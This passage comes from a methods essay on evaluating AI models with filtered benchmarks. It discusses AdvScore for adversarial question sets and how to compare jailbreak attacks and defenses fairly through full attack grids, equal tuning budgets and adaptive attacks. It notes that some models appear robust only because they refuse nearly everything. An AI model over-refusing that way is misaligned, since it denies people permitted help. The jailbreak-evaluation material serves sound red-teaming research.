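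Suppose the lead changes by at most 5 points over each tenth of the scale, so *L* is 0.5. MATH-500 has a mismatch of 0.164 from an even spread of difficulty, which could shift the lead by up to 8 points. Keeping only the hardest fifth of an evenly spread pool would create a mismatch of 0.4, which could shift the lead by up to 20 points. Sun and colleagues found a mismatch of at least 0.10 in 10 of the 25 benchmarks they examined. They use an even spread as the default reference when nobody knows which mix matters, but the original pool is a more natural reference for a filtered test.

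Reweighting by difficulty corrects for the excess of hard questions but not for the filter model's disadvantage, because the kept questions at each level of difficulty still favor other models. Estimating difficulty also takes a lot of computation. For most of the benchmarks, Sun and colleagues ran 12 models up to 32 times on each question.

Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use item response theory to check whether a test meant to fool models still does. For each question, they estimate how much more likely a skilled person is to answer correctly than a skilled model. They call this margin μ and calculate:

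AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

Here δ is the disagreement among expert humans, which may mean the question is flawed, and κ measures how well the question separates strong from weak answerers. A negative score means that models do better than people. They compared four datasets using ten models:

| Dataset | Margin μ | Disagreement δ | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
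| TrickMe | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | −0.12 | 0.11 | −0.21 |

TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years as models improved. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022. Researchers can therefore use AdvScore to detect when a test is no longer harder for models than for people. But it needs many human answers, and it doesn't recover a model's score on the original pool. The penalty for flawed questions is also mild, because δ can't exceed 0.5 and so reduces the margin by at most a third.

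Sung and colleagues built AdvQA themselves and used AdvScore to reward its question writers, so AdvQA's first place on AdvScore is weak evidence that it would also rank first on another measure.

### Comparing attacks fairly

Chouldechova and colleagues say attack success rates can be compared only if they estimate things that are meaningful to compare and the measurements are valid. In their example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be misleading however many patients took part. Similarly, a larger sample can't fix a comparison between one attack's results on resistant models and another's on easy ones.

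The most direct remedy is to run every attack on every model, as in Jailbreak Foundry, so that nobody can favor a new attack by testing it only where the old one fails. But 30 attacks on ten models require 300 sets of runs, and the models still have to be a reasonable sample of those that matter. Testing a new attack on a few additional defenses requires fewer runs. Carlini and colleagues suggest including some defenses that other researchers have already broken, as well as models deliberately built to be breakable. This can reveal an attack that works only on its original target.

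A full grid can still favor whichever attack the researchers tuned most carefully. To prevent this, researchers should tune each attack with the same number of trial runs, using development models and requests excluded from the final results. If they try 50 settings for one attack and five for another, they are more likely to find a good setting for the first, but also more likely to choose one that did well only by chance. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every setting so that others can check for uneven tuning.

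The attacks need equal budgets in the final test as well. Nguyen and colleagues recommend matching the number of responses, but point out that computation can still differ because some attacks use helper models or long gradient calculations. Researchers should report each attack's computation separately.

Attackers have different budgets, so a plot of success against budget is more useful than a single number. Suppose one attack succeeds on the first try for 30% of requests and never succeeds on the rest, while a second has an independent 5% chance on each try. The first attack leads by 25 points after one try, the two are about equal after seven, and the second leads by 64% to 30% after 20. For images, Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar plot of success against the size of the permitted change, which is also one of the diagnostic checks for a failed search.

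To support a claim that a defense is robust, researchers also need an adaptive attack on that defense. Such an attack removes much of the error that comes from a poorly fitted attack, but it takes expert time and doesn't give a fair ranking of defenses. A report could therefore give both a defense's score against a common set of attacks and its lowest score against any attack so far, as RobustBench does.

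Some models may resist attacks because they refuse nearly everything or can't interpret the attack prompt. Carlini and colleagues ask for a defense's accuracy when it isn't under attack, and Maple and colleagues advise reading safety scores alongside capability scores. Following all these rules doesn't guarantee a sound result. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defense could satisfy their whole checklist, while some of the strongest defenses at the time didn't.

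### When a hard-only set is enough

A set built only from failures remains the most efficient way to find more failures. Suppose two models are each 98% accurate and their scores on individual questions have a correlation of 0.5. The second model will fail about 20 of 1,000 random questions, but about 510 of 1,000 questions that the first model missed. Finding those 1,000 questions requires testing the first model on about 50,000, but builders only have to do this once, and everyone else can reuse the set. Reviewers then have to separate the real mistakes from the flawed questions.

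Selection can also reduce the number of subjects a comparison needs. In the FDA's example, an old drug works for 80% of patients and a new one for 90%, and a trial would need about 600 patients to detect the difference reliably. If the new drug works for half of the patients who don't respond to the old one, a trial in that group would need fewer than 40. Researchers would first have to try the old drug on about 200 patients to find 40 who don't respond. In AI research, researchers have often done this screening already for earlier papers.

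A hard-only set is enough to show that a defense can be broken within its threat model, or that a new model can solve valid problems that earlier models couldn't. Developers can also use it to check whether an update has fixed known mistakes. New runs of both the old and new methods on this set can show which one to try when the old method has failed, as the clozapine trial did for doctors.
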